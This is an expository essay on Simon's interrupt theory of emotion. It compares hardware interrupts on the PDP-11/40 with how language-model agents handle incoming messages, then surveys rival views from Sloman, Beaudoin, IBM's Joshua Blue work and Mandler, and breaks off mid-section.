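# Simon's interrupt theory of emotion and interruption in language-model agents

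## Interrupts in computers and the workings of a language-model agent

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, published his interrupt theory of emotion in 1967. In this theory, the function of emotion is to let a mind that does one thing at a time drop its current goal when something urgent comes up. Computers already had a similar mechanism, the interrupt, which is a signal that makes a processor set aside an unfinished program and run another. Language-model agents, programs that work through a task by generating text and acting on it, also do mostly one thing at a time. It is hard to tell whether they have anything like an interrupt, partly because programmers also use the word for things that don't interrupt anything.

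### How a processor handles an interrupt

A processor carries out a program one instruction at a time. An instruction is a small step, such as adding two numbers or moving a number from memory into a register, one of a handful of storage cells inside the processor. One register, the program counter, holds the address of the next instruction. A program's state therefore consists of the contents of memory and the registers, and a machine that saves both can stop the program and resume it later.

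Suppose a computer is copying a large file from one disk to another. The copying program reads a block, writes it, adds one to a count and repeats. No part of the program deals with the power supply. Halfway through, the mains voltage begins to fall. What happens next depends on the machine. The PDP-11/40, a minicomputer of the early 1970s, is a good example because its manufacturer, DEC, set out every step in the handbook.

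First there is the signal. Circuits outside the copying program monitor the supply, and when a nominal 115 volts drops below 95 they start the power-failure sequence. (The handbook classes this event as a trap and not as an interrupt, but the processor follows the same procedure for both.)

A signal must have a high enough priority to interrupt a processor. The PDP-11/40's processor runs at one of eight priority levels, 0 to 7, and a device can interrupt it only with a request at a higher level than the current one. A program can deliberately block requests by setting the processor's level, which engineers call masking. At level 6, for example, the processor ignores requests from a teletype, which normally makes them at level 4. Loss of power ranks above level 7, so no setting can block it.

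Computers differ in what they do with masked signals and in how they rank interrupts. *Automatic interrupt system for a data processor* (Thompson, Perkins and colleagues, 1966), a patent issued the year before Simon's paper, describes a machine that blocks its response to some low-priority interrupts while it handles another, but keeps a record of them. The machine gives power failure the highest priority and treats it as "always pre-emptive" (preemption means taking the processor away from an unfinished task). On the PDP-11/40, several programming faults take priority over a power failure that occurs at the same moment. In both machines, people fixed the ranking beforehand, and the processor does not work out how much a falling voltage matters.

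Before a processor handles an interrupt, it has to save its place in the current program. Green Tea Press' *Multitasking*, a textbook chapter on operating systems, says that every instruction should either complete or behave as if it had never started. Comer (2025), in *Xinu Student Notes module 12*, accordingly describes an interrupt as a function call that occurs between two instructions. The PDP-11/40 copies the program counter and a status word, which includes the priority level, into memory. It then loads new values for both from a memory location reserved for this kind of event, which makes it jump to the handler, the routine that deals with the event.

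The power-failure handler has two milliseconds to store the remaining registers and put the disks and other devices into a safe condition before the power goes. The instruction that ends a handler takes 2.9 microseconds, so there is time for nearly 700 instructions of that length. The machine's main memory is magnetic and keeps its contents without power. When the supply comes back, a power-up routine can restore the registers, and the copying program continues from the instruction it had reached. The program can detect the interruption only from the time on the clock.

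After an interrupt, the processor usually resumes the program it was running, but the operating system may switch to a different one. This is called a context switch, and it is slower than running a handler and returning because the system must save every register, not just the few that the handler needs. It takes thousands of processor cycles, according to Green Tea Press. Handlers can also be interrupted. On the PDP-11/40, a higher-priority request can interrupt a handler, and the processor saves the handler's place in the same way. Other requests have to wait, which is one reason handlers should be quick, according to course notes from Harvey Mudd College.

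### Polling, queues, callbacks and timeouts

The copying program could do without an interrupt if it checked the voltage itself after every block. Such repeated checking by the running program is called polling. Course notes from UC Davis compare it to owning a telephone with no bell and having to keep saying hello into the receiver. But Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2019) point out in *I/O Devices* that checking a fast device takes less time than handling an interrupt, and that a flood of interrupts can keep a machine so busy with handlers that no ordinary program runs. Polling cannot respond before the next check. If a block takes a tenth of a second to copy, a warning that leaves two milliseconds to act will usually be noticed too late.

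A queue holds new work until the current work has ended, so a power warning at the back of one would be handled too late to be useful. JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, uses a queue. According to MDN's documentation page *The event loop*, the system finishes each message completely before it starts the next, so a web page can't react to a click during a long computation.

A callback is code that one program hands to another in advance, to run when some event occurs. The term doesn't specify whether the callback preempts the current program or waits until that program yields control.

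A timeout is a time limit after which something else is to happen, and it too may or may not take the processor away from unfinished work. In an example from MDN, a program sets a timer for 500 milliseconds and then runs a loop for two seconds, and the timer's callback runs only after the loop ends. On the PDP-11/40, by contrast, if a device fails to answer a signal within 15 microseconds, the processor abandons the instruction and jumps to a handler.

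### Inside a language-model agent

A language model is a neural network that operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form. One run of the network from input to output is a forward pass. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the pass yields a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary:

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Each pass through the network produces only a probability for each token that could come next. To generate a sentence, the software around the network chooses one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. This cycle, called the generation loop, continues until the model produces a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. A reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes.

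If every pass started from nothing, it would repeat nearly all the work of the pass before. Models avoid this by storing the intermediate results that later tokens will need. In the standard design these belong to the attention layers, in which each token draws on the ones before it, and the store, the cache, grows with every token. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, note that most leading open-weight models now mix in layers of other sorts. A common one keeps a state S of fixed size and updates it at each token by the rule

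Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Aₜ + Bₜ

where the matrices A and B depend on the incoming token. In ordinary use the cache, of either kind, contains nothing that the software could not compute again from the tokens themselves.

The context window limits how long the sequence can get. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's programming agent, defines it as the largest number of tokens that a model can use in one call, including both input and output. Part of that space often goes to a reasoning trace, which is text that the model writes for itself before it answers. The model generates the trace one token at a time, in the same loop as the rest of its output.

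To act on the world, a model needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that supplies the model's inputs, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and controls when the model runs again. A tool call is a stretch of output in an agreed format that names a program to run and the details to run it with. Usage of these terms varies. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) calls the software around the model the harness, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop that calls the model and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model receives. "Scaffold" in the broad sense covers both.

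### Where new information can enter

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a folder of photographs to a backup drive and confirm that every file arrived. The scaffold joins its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request into one sequence of tokens, and the network processes it, filling the cache. The model then generates a short reasoning trace about checking the free space first, followed by a tool call to check it. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the sequence and starts the generation loop again. A second tool call copies the files, which takes ten minutes, and a third compares the two lists of files. The turn ends when the model produces a message to the user with no tool call in it. A turn is everything from the user's request to this final reply, and OpenAI says it may contain hundreds of tool calls.

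Suppose the user discovers, soon after making the request, that the backup drive is failing, and types a message to say so. A message that arrives during a forward pass cannot affect that pass, because the input was complete when the pass began. Between passes, the mathematics allows the software to add the user's words to the sequence before the model generates another token. An ordinary scaffold instead lets the model finish its reasoning and its tool call.

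The model does not compute while the copying command runs. The user's message waits in the scaffold, and the command keeps copying photographs to the bad drive unless a programmer has given the scaffold a way to stop it without calling the model. When the command ends, the scaffold has to call the model again anyway, and it can include the user's message with the command's output. This is a natural point for steering, which means inserting a new message into an agent's work while it is still in progress. Yakushev and colleagues report that current coding assistants offer steering, although the companies have not disclosed exactly how it works. A scaffold without steering holds the message until the turn ends.

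An ordinary agent differs from the file copy on the PDP-11/40 mainly in how long an interrupt may have to wait. During the file copy, the longest wait was one instruction, a matter of microseconds, whereas an agent may have to finish a tool call or a whole turn first. Yakushev and colleagues attribute this to developers having built the models for sequences and trained them on turn-based interaction. That history doesn't imply that the network itself prevents faster interruption.

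The field's use of the word "interrupt" can mislead. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) modelled an early agent on an operating system. When an event occurs, such as a user's message, the end of an upload or the tick of a timer, the scaffold turns it into text, adds it to the model's input and runs the model. Unless the output requests another run, the model then stays idle until the next event. The paper gives a "scheduled interrupt" as an example of such an event, but this is not an interrupt by the definition above, because it starts an idle model and displaces no unfinished program.

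Another feature of MemGPT is more like the power warning, because it signals the system's own condition while there is still some time to act. When the input fills about 70 per cent of the context window, the scaffold inserts a warning, and the model can then save what it needs before the scaffold clears out older material. However, the warning goes into a queue of messages and reaches the model as part of the input to its next run, not in the middle of one.

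The first question about a language-model agent is whether anything in it works as an interrupt, either within a forward pass, in the generation loop, in a second process that runs alongside, or in the scaffold. The second is whether such a mechanism, if it exists, would have anything to do with emotion. A yes to the first question does not imply a yes to the second. It would be very odd to say that the PDP-11/40 was afraid, even though it had signals, priorities, masking, a saved state and a routine for the imminent loss of its own power.

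## Simon's theory: emotion as the interruption of a serial mind

Simon wrote his paper to answer a criticism of computer programs that simulate human thought. He and his colleagues had spent a decade explaining human problem solving as many simple steps on symbols, and they tested the explanations by writing programs that took those steps. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in *Science* that such programs lacked three features of human thought: it is part of a long process of growth and development, it begins in close association with emotions and feelings and never entirely loses that association, and it serves several motives at once, as almost everything people do does.

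Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, accepted this as a fair description of existing programs. Most of them pursued a single top-level goal, and emotion had almost no place in them. He left growth and development for another paper and set out to answer the other two objections. He wrote that his subject was human behaviour, "not the capabilities of computers", so applying the theory to a machine extends it. He took his facts about emotion from Donald Hebb, Donald Lindsley and others who studied the brain, and claimed no new ones. He added a way of fitting those facts into a theory of thinking as information processing.

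He dealt with the two objections separately. Most of the first half of the paper argues that a mind can serve many motives without emotion. He brings in emotion only to deal with a problem that remains at the end.

### A mind that does one thing at a time

Simon began by assuming that the central nervous system works serially, doing only a few things at a time, and that a tightly organised hierarchy of goals directs it. He found both assumptions in most information-processing theories of thinking.

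"A few things at a time" means little until "thing" and "time" are defined. Given long enough, any serial system can do a great deal, and an observer who checks only occasionally can't tell whether it did the work in sequence or all at once. Simon therefore set the unit of time at about 100 milliseconds, because the simplest reflexes take about that long, and counted things in "chunks", single familiar items such as a digit or a short word. He then assumed that whatever happens in the nervous system during a tenth of a second affects only about seven chunks out of everything in memory. Larger pieces of thinking are long sequences of these small ones. Memorising a pair of unrelated nonsense syllables, for example, takes about 30 seconds, or 300 of Simon's time units, and little else can go on meanwhile.

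He offered two kinds of support. One was evidence, from everyday life and the laboratory, that people can attend to only a few chunks at once. He allowed that much happens in the nervous system outside consciousness, but some processes need this limited attention.

His other argument, about design, was that parallel components that exchange results need a coordinator, which would itself be serial. Suppose two components run in parallel, and each leaves its results in a memory the other can read. The first needs some indication of how recently the second updated its results, or it will act on stale ones. The more often they exchange results, the more exact their timing has to be. Patting your head while rubbing your stomach, for example, is feasible only under a supervising program that keeps the two movements in step.

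Simon mostly asserted the last step of this argument without proving it. The argument also applies only to components that depend closely on each other. It therefore doesn't rule out the kind of process that Simon's theory of emotion requires, which runs by itself, reports occasionally, and needs very little coordination. He knew of at least one rival design, Walter Reitman's highly parallel program ARGUS, but thought it too little developed to judge.

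Simon illustrates a goal hierarchy with a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street. The walker walks the length of a block, crosses an intersection, and repeats both until he arrives. Walking the length of a block is a subroutine, a smaller program in which he steps with the left foot, steps with the right, and checks for the end of the block. An interpreter, the part of the system that carries out instructions, works down through the levels until it reaches something it can do at once. It also has to keep its place at every level, so halfway along a block, the walker's nervous system must keep track of both which foot comes next and which part of the journey it has reached.

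In a system like this, every step serves the goal at the top. But hunger, fear or a sudden movement can interrupt people with demands "entirely unrelated to the goal hierarchy in current control". Even without interruption, people seem to respond to several goals at once. Simon's example is a speaker who watches the listeners' faces while talking and may want to please or impress them, or earn their love, as well as inform them.

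### Many motives without emotion

A serial system must end one subroutine before it returns to the program that called it, and Simon listed four ways a subroutine can end. It may achieve its goal, as when a chess program finds a checkmate. It may do "well enough", which Simon called satisficing, as when the program stops at a move that wins at least a pawn without looking for the best move. It may run out of time and return the best option found so far, which he called impatience. Or it may try a certain set of methods, fail with all of them and stop, which he called discouragement. Programs of the time already contained such rules, and a programmer could combine them freely.

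These are all forms of goal termination, the ordinary ending of a task, and none is an interrupt. Impatience most resembles one because it can stop a search that has found nothing, but its time limit is part of the search and expires at the same moment whether or not anything more important has come up.

If each goal's program eventually ends, a single processor can pursue several goals in turn. In queuing, a need such as hunger evokes a new goal, which waits until the program for the current goal has ended. Simon attached two conditions to queuing. Meeting all the needs must, on average, take only a small fraction of the time available. Each goal must also arise long enough before survival depends on achieving it, so the hunger mechanism has to suit both how much food the body can store and how long a search for food usually takes.

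For needs that recur more or less regularly, such as sleep, the system can instead use time allocation, a fixed cycle in which each phase belongs to a particular goal. Moving to the next phase may well leave a task unfinished, so time allocation can involve preemption, but the switches happen on schedule, regardless of what is happening in the world.

A system can also serve several motives in a single action, because a goal can consist of many criteria. Simon gives the example of a gentleman who satisfies his hunger by dressing for dinner and eating cooked, legally obtained roast beef with a knife and fork. Simon saw no need to single out one of these criteria as *the* goal. It would be equally correct, at least when asking what makes the program stop, to say that the man's goal is to dine in his dinner jacket. When choosing a move, chess programs of the period similarly weighed the safety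 of their pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's freedom to move, although they examined possibilities one at a time.

Simon thought this answered Neisser's point about multiple motives, at least qualitatively. In his view, existing programs seemed single-minded mainly because their programmers had given them too few criteria, not because a serial design ruled out anything richer. He used "motivation" to mean whatever controls attention at a given time. The system described so far has motivation but no special mechanism for emotion, and nothing it has to do requires one.

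### When waiting is dangerous

The remaining problem is deadlines. To survive, an organism has to achieve certain goals by certain times, which its environment determines regardless of what the organism is doing. Simon called the resulting demands real-time needs. In a mild environment, a new goal can be put on a list for later, but he observed that in the real world it sometimes can't be put off.

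A system with real-time needs must therefore be interruptible, which Simon said requires two things. First, some processing must go on continuously, or almost continuously, to notice conditions that call for an interruption. Second, this noticing program must be able to interrupt and set aside the current program when it detects "real-time needs of high priority". The system may then abandon the interrupted program or resume it after dealing with the need.

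Continuous noticing seems to clash with the assumption of a serial mind, since it has to run alongside the main task. Simon's answer was that noticing must happen "substantially in parallel" with the task, but that a system might achieve this by "high-frequency time sharing of a single serial processor", switching rapidly between the task and noticing. This concession means that a system needs no separate watcher if it checks often enough, so the difference between an interrupt and polling becomes one of degree. Even the file-copying program that polls the voltage between blocks might satisfy Simon if the blocks were small enough. He did not say how often the system must check, but the needs themselves suggest that the gap between checks plus the response time must be shorter than the time left to act.

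His first example of such a system was EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), a program Edward Feigenbaum had written as a theory of how people learn lists by heart. In experiments on this kind of learning, a device called a memory drum turned to show one nonsense syllable after another. EPAM detected when the drum turned and could break off its learning to attend to the new syllable. *A Theory of the Serial Position Effect* (Feigenbaum and Simon, 1961) presents a related theory, in which a serial mechanism with a very small immediate memory takes some number of seconds, *k*, to learn an average item. If the drum turns sooner than that, the learner is still busy with the old syllable, and it would miss some of the new ones if it always finished first.

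### Hunger, thirst and one long task

Simon's other example was a system of bodily drives. Each drive's level rises with the hours of deprivation, generally faster for needs with smaller stores. When the level crosses the drive's threshold, meeting that need becomes an urgent goal and interrupts the current program. Simon had described such a system in a chapter of his 1957 book *Models of Man*. According to the bibliography *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, that chapter was originally the 1956 paper "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment".

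The 1967 paper gives no figures for the drives, so all the numbers in the following example are invented. An animal can go 20 hours without water and 40 hours without food. If 0 means fully satisfied and 100 means death, then *t* hours after the animal last drank and last ate, the levels are

thirst = 5*t*

hunger = 2.5*t*

Finding water takes 3 hours and finding food takes 4. Thirst becomes urgent at a threshold of 70 and hunger at 60. At hour 0 the animal has just eaten and drunk its fill, and it starts digging a burrow, which takes 22 hours of work. We first consider what happens if a drive that crosses its threshold joins a queue, and then what happens if it interrupts the digging.

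| Hour | With queuing | With interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Thirst reaches 70 and joins the queue. The animal keeps digging. | Thirst reaches 70. The animal stops digging, with 8 hours of work left, and looks for water. |
| 17 | Thirst is 85. This is the last moment at which a search for water could succeed. | The animal drinks, thirst falls to 0, and digging resumes. |
| 20 | Thirst reaches 100. The animal dies with 2 hours of digging left. | Thirst is 15. The animal is still digging. |
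| 24 | | Hunger reaches 60. The animal stops digging, with 1 hour of work left, and looks for food. |
| 28 | | The animal eats, hunger falls to 0, and digging resumes. |
| 29 | | The burrow is finished. |

Queuing kills the animal because the goal of drinking arises only 6 hours before death, when the task still has 8 hours to run, even though the drive and the queue both work correctly. If the animal had finished its burrow at hour 16, it would have drunk at hour 19, with its thirst at 95. Whether a queue is safe therefore depends on the length of the current task as well as on the need.

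The interruption at hour 24, however, was unnecessary. A search for food takes 4 hours, during which hunger rises by 10, so the animal could safely have waited until its hunger reached 90, at hour 36. It could have finished the burrow in one more hour and eaten at hour 29, with its hunger at 72.5. A fixed threshold does not depend on how close the task is to completion. Raising the hunger threshold would prevent this mistake, but would leave less margin on days when food is hard to find. The book chapter *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, a modern restatement of Simon's theory, makes the general point that no alarm setting is best for everyone in every situation, because the costs of false alarms and missed ones vary.

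Time allocation would also have saved the animal. If it had stopped to look for water every 12 hours, whatever else it was doing, it would have left the burrow with its thirst at 60 and drunk at hour 15. A fixed schedule works for thirst because thirst rises at a steady rate, but the animal can't schedule its response to a hawk, which could appear at any time. Although hunger and thirst make the arithmetic of interruption easy to follow, the need for interruption is clearest when the organism can't predict an event.

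### What interrupts people

Simon grouped the real-time needs of human beings into three classes. The first arises from uncertain events in the environment, when a loud noise or other strong stimulus signals danger. The second is physiological and usually signals that the body is about to run out of something. The third comes from memory, when one thought calls up another that is as "loud" as a noise. His example is the arousal of anxiety, which can interrupt a person who is well fed, in no danger and sitting in a silent room.

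Simon wrote most about sudden, intense stimuli, which people are more likely to notice when they don't expect them. These stimuli have three kinds of effect. First, they substantially disrupt the brain's electrical activity, as recorded by an electroencephalogram. Simon, like others before him, interpreted this as an interruption of the interpreter that manages the hierarchy of goals, with a new hierarchy replacing the old one. Second, they arouse the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heartbeat and sweating, and prepare the body for exertion. Third, people report feelings.

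The order of these effects matters to the theory because, if bodily arousal came first and caused the change in the brain, the interruption would be a by-product of emotion. Simon thought the weight of evidence favoured the opposite order. He cited Lindsley's review of experiments in which animals still showed normal emotional behaviour after many of the connections between their central and autonomic nervous systems had been destroyed. These experiments show that the behaviour does not require those connections to be intact. They are weaker evidence about what comes first in a healthy animal, and they do not show what the injured animals felt.

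The stimulus determines which program runs after an interruption. The program may be as simple as a startle, or as long and purposeful as a trained soldier's response to the sound of approaching aircraft. Simon followed Hebb in holding that emotion interrupts behaviour more often than it disrupts it. The response is mostly adaptive because it is either inherited or learned.

Simon explained disruption as continual interruption. A stimulus that is both intense and persistent may keep interrupting the response it set off, until the organism can make no organised response at all. The soldier running for shelter, for example, might stop at each new explosion and start again in a different direction. The PDP-11/40's priority levels gave it some protection against this. Simon described no such definite mechanism in people, though he came closest to one in a remark about rats in a maze. A hungry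 rat can learn where it will receive an electric shock, although the shock has nothing to do with food, because the shock interrupts its search and captures its attention. Simon predicted that a hungrier rat would be less sensitive to such interruptions and would learn less from them. If he was right, the threshold for interruption depends partly on the strength of the current goal.

### Learning, and the trouble with other people

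According to Simon, learning can change an interrupt system in two ways. Stimuli can gain or lose the power to interrupt, and the organism can acquire new responses or improve old ones.

A beginner cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road, but with practice these interruptions become rare. Simon attributed this to the cyclist replacing a single-purpose program with one whose goal is to carry on the conversation while keeping balance. Staying upright is then one of several criteria within an ordinary task, rather than an emergency. Practice also teaches the rider to correct a wobble by the right amount, whereas a beginner tends to overcorrect, which causes another wobble and another interruption. As interruptions become rarer, signs of emotion become less frequent and less intense. Simon concluded that emotion accompanies urgent needs that arise unexpectedly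 and in unfamiliar circumstances.

Learning can also make things worse. If someone fails to meet an urgent need and suffers for it, the next response may be hastier and less suitable. Simon noted that the classic methods for producing neurosis in the laboratory place excessive real-time demands on the organism.

Simon thought that any satisfactory theory of emotion had to explain why dealings with other people involve so much of it. He argued that urgent needs arise where the environment changes quickly and unpredictably. A flying stone or a lost footing can create such a need, but other people are the most active and consequential part of a person's environment. Anyone who works with others has to attend to their reactions in real time while getting on with the task.

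The two kinds of learning have opposite effects on emotion in social life. As people grow up, they learn more cues that call for an interruption, such as a change in someone's tone of voice, which should make social life more emotional. They also learn to anticipate people and respond to them well, which should make it less emotional. An experienced salesman, for example, finds customers less stressful because he can better predict how they will react to him. Simon admitted that his theory made no definite prediction about the net effect. Common observation suggested to him that emotion in social life increases through adolescence and gradually declines in adulthood. His theory would fit the reverse pattern equally well, so this pattern is no evidence for it.

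### What Simon left out

Simon called "emotion" a traditional label for "a mixed bag of phenomena" that might involve diverse mechanisms. In a footnote, he conceded that his theory probably does not explain intense aesthetic emotion, such as a listener may feel at a concert. The listener's body may be strongly aroused, but the arousal does not come from an interruption.

Simon also said that he would largely ignore autonomic arousal and feelings in order to concentrate on the change of goals. He assumed, "perhaps not implausibly", that feelings result from internal stimuli that the aroused autonomic system produces. Neisser had complained that programs lacked the close association of human thinking with emotions *and feelings*, and Simon ended by saying that information-processing theories could readily acquire it. His reply is incomplete, because he gave an account of how urgent needs redirect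 thinking but only an assumption about where feelings come from.

Simon also did not settle on how closely interruption and emotion are related. In the summary at the start of the paper, he wrote that the interruption mechanism has "the properties usually ascribed to emotion". Later he found a close connection between the interrupt system and "much of what is usually called emotional behavior". In the conclusion he wrote of "an interruption mechanism, that is, emotion", and added that some existing theories already contained rudimentary mechanisms of this kind. Taken literally, the conclusion implies that EPAM had a rudimentary emotion whenever the memory drum turned. The more cautious wording implies only that EPAM shared one component with creatures that have emotions, which is all the evidence in the paper supports. The footnote on music also supports the more cautious wording, since it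 allows for emotion without interruption.

### Six tests for an interrupt system

Simon stated two requirements, one for noticing and one for setting the current program aside. Separating these into their parts and adding conditions from elsewhere in his paper gives six tests for any system, living or artificial. Simon did not make this list himself. The tests are for an interrupt system in his sense, not for emotion.

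1. *A task is under way.* Simon did not list this as a requirement, but his wording presupposes it, because a system can set aside only a program that is running. He treated the other case separately: when a new goal arises in an organism that is at rest, the organism simply starts on it.

2. *Noticing goes on alongside the task.* This is a stated requirement. By Simon's own concession, rapid switching between the task and the noticing is enough.

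3. *There is a measure of urgency.* Simon required the needs to be of "high priority" but did not say how a system should rank them. The drive thresholds, and his remarks on intense and unexpected stimuli, give examples. The least that would pass is some rule that separates the signals that should stop the task from those that can wait.

4. *The signal preempts the task.* This too is a stated requirement. A new goal that waits for the task to end does not meet it, and neither does a task that stops because it has succeeded, settled for good enough, used up its time or run out of methods.

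5. *A response follows, and the system then drops the old task or resumes it.* Simon allowed for both outcomes when he stated his requirements. That the response should suit the stimulus comes from his later account of emotional behaviour. Resuming also depends on the system having kept its place, which he discussed only in connection with the goal hierarchy.

6. *The system learns* which signals should interrupt it, or how to respond to them. This comes entirely from the later part of the paper, where Simon wrote that such learning *can* occur. It is the least binding of the six, and a system that fails it may still have an interrupt. The PDP-11/40's power-failure sequence is an example: it passes the other five tests, but its thousandth power failure would run exactly like its first.

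## Rival views: is the interrupt the emotion, or only part of it?

The PDP-11/40 meets nearly all the criteria for an interrupt system, but nobody thinks it has emotions. So either emotion requires something more than an interrupt system, or it is a different kind of thing. Simon's successors have mostly kept his interrupt but disagreed about what to add to it.

### A state that nobody designed

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who moved into artificial intelligence, adopted Simon's picture of a mind with many motives and limited attention, but drew a different conclusion from it. In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) traced emotions to interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions. When something fulfils or violates one motive, or a person imagines that it does, this can interfere with the processes that serve other motives. They argued that a robot with limited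 capacity in a fast-changing world would need certain mechanisms, and that these would make emotional states possible, wanted or not, without engineers building emotions in. In a later Usenet post, Sloman credited the key idea to Simon and wrote that such mechanisms "incidentally" can generate emotional states. He added that *feeling* an emotion would require further mechanisms for self-monitoring.

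*A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) describes a small imaginary world for studying these mechanisms. A computer outside a nursery, called the nursemaid, has to keep as many robot babies alive as possible. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of battery or fall ill, and they start to hit each other when an area gets crowded. Simple robot nannies report problems to the nursemaid and carry the babies on its instructions. The nursemaid can't plan for many problems at once, and events in the nursery continue while it plans.

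Each problem reaches the nursemaid as a signal, and the sender computes the signal's intensity with a simple rule. For example, the intensity rises as a baby gets closer to a ditch. The signal's *insistence* is based on this intensity. Insistence is a quick, rough measure of importance and urgency, and it determines how strongly the signal tends to get attention. A filter lets a signal through only if its insistence exceeds a threshold, which rises when the current task is urgent and important.

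Insistence has to be rough because a proper assessment would take too long. The nursemaid would have to consider how much the goal matters compared with its other goals, how soon it will be too late, what a rescue would require and whether a nanny is nearby. It has too little capacity for this kind of thinking. If it thought carefully about every signal before deciding whether to think about it, the filter would not protect that capacity. Beaudoin and Sloman therefore accept that the filter will make mistakes.

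In their scenario, the nursemaid finds at time 12 that one area holds four babies, one more than is safe, and sends itself a signal of intensity 3. At time 14 a nanny reports a baby with a low battery, at intensity 4. The nursemaid first has a nanny move one baby next door to relieve the crowding, then starts on the battery. At time 16, while it is still working on the battery, its parallel monitoring detects that one of the older babies is missing. This produces a signal of intensity 5, which interrupts the planning. The nursemaid asks every nanny for a view of its area, arranges to send out a search if the baby is still missing a little later, and returns to the battery. Meanwhile a third baby's battery is also running low, but the nursemaid does not attend to it.

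The scenario gives no threshold, but suppose it is 4.5 while the nursemaid plans for the battery. A report about the missing baby, at 5, exceeds it, and a report about the third baby at, say, 3 does not. If the threshold were 5.5, the report about the missing baby would also have to wait.

So far, the nursemaid works as Simon's theory describes. It passes the first five tests and fails only the one for learning, which Beaudoin and Sloman left for a more sophisticated model. If an interruption is an emotion, then the nursemaid's interruption at time 16 was an emotion.

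The nursemaid was not yet in the state that interested Sloman and Croucher, however. Beaudoin named that state *perturbance* in his 1994 thesis, to avoid fruitless arguments about what "emotion" ought to mean. *Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) defines it as a state in which insistent motives distract or otherwise influence a mind's deliberate thinking, and the mind's control over its own thinking can't easily suppress them. The nursemaid can enter this state even when all its parts work properly. The insistence of a missing-baby signal depends partly on how long the nursemaid has gone without news of the baby. Suppose the insistence rises by 1 every two units of time, and the nursemaid, having done all it can, decides to leave the matter until time 30. The signal still returns, at 6 by time 18, at 7 by time 20 and at 8 by time 22. If the nursemaid needs one unit to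 dismiss it each time, and half a unit to find its place in the battery plan, it has only half a unit in every two for planning. A plan that needs two units of thought then takes eight. Raising the threshold to 7.5 would stop these interruptions until time 22, but it would also block a report, at intensity 7, of a baby on the edge of a ditch.

Sloman and Croucher compared this to thrashing, in which a computer with too many tasks for its resources spends most of its time switching between them. The designers of an operating system include each part for a good reason and don't intend the system to thrash, but the parts produce thrashing under heavy load.

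Perturbance also differs from Simon's interrupt because it is a disposition. A person in love who concentrates on a demanding job for an hour may not think of the other person once, but the thoughts still tend to break in and will do so when the filter relaxes. An insistent motive may also influence thinking without stopping it, for example by making it slower or more careful. Beaudoin and colleagues object that Simon had no notion of insistence. This is slightly unfair, since his drive levels and thresholds served some of the same purpose, and he expected a very hungry rat to be harder to interrupt. But his theory has no state that persists between one interruption and the next.

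A tune that a person can't get out of their head is an awkward case for this theory too. The tune may be neither important nor urgent, yet it keeps coming back, so it counts as a perturbance, though few people would call it an emotion. Beaudoin and colleagues accept the example and infer that the line between cognition and emotion isn't sharp. Their position is consistent, but perturbance can't simply replace the interrupt in a definition of emotion, because it also covers things that are not emotions.

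### Does a mind need a part for emotion?

In *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002) argued that a program meant to learn from experience as people do needs a mechanism specifically for producing emotional states. They worked at IBM on Joshua Blue, a design for such a program, and thought it a mistake to leave emotion out of the design and wait for it to appear as a by-product.

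Alvarado and colleagues' best argument is that a general mechanism saves the designer work. Conflicts between processes can arise in more ways than anyone can foresee, and without such a mechanism the designer has to specify a response to each. The mechanism could use just two quantities, arousal and valence (how good or bad something is). For example, a robot might nearly fall at the first staircase it meets. It has no rule about staircases, but a strong "bad" signal could narrow its attention, fix the event in its memory and make it cautious at the next one. Alvarado and colleagues wanted emotion to coordinate the system's different levels in this way, and also to help the system respond to novelty, attach meaning to its experiences and acquire new goals.

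Alvarado and colleagues also cited experiments in which psychologists altered people's emotional state and found changes in memory, perception and attention. A good mood, for example, helps people learn and solve problems, and they doubted that alarms and conflicts over resources could explain this. The same objection applies to Simon, because nearly everything in his theory of emotion concerns trouble.

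The IBM argument depends on a very broad idea of emotion. "Emotionless cognition only appears to happen," Alvarado and colleagues write, and they count states far below anyone's notice. Sloman (2004) answers such claims in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* If "emotion" covers every goal and preference, then intelligence does need emotion, but only in the trivial sense that nobody acts without wanting something. If the word refers to one part of a mind disrupting another, then intelligence doesn't need it and often suffers from it. Sloman also rejects the popular inference from brain damage that intelligence needs emotion, which the neurologist Antonio Damasio drew and the IBM paper uses. Patients with injured frontal lobes may lose both their judgement and some of their capacity for emotion, but two abilities can depend on the same machinery without either depending on the other.

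Alvarado and colleagues took Sloman to mean that emotion, as a by-product, has no direct causal role in thought or behaviour. But a by-product can still have direct effects, as when a traffic jam that no driver intended makes people late. Beaudoin and colleagues write that perturbance has no function but matters a great deal, since whatever controls a mind's deliberate thinking controls the agent. The remaining dispute is whether one component exists in order to produce emotional states. Even supporters of the perturbance theory can be unclear on this. In *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, Beaudoin quotes with approval a commentary by the philosopher Margaret Boden whose account of emotion is much closer to IBM's view than to Sloman's. Boden praises the theory for its message that emotions are "controlling and scheduling mechanisms" essential to any complex intelligence.

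Sloman's arguments show that a mind might have emotions without an emotion component, but not that human minds lack one. The effects of good moods suggest that something in people does more than raise alarms.

### The body, the act and the kind of signal

George Mandler, a psychologist, began writing about interruption in 1964, three years before Simon's paper. He too thought that emotion is likely when something interrupts what a person is doing, but he saw the interruption as only the trigger. In his account, the interruption arouses the autonomic nervous system, and the person's evaluation of what has happened determines which emotion they feel, so the same pounding heart can be part of fear or anger.

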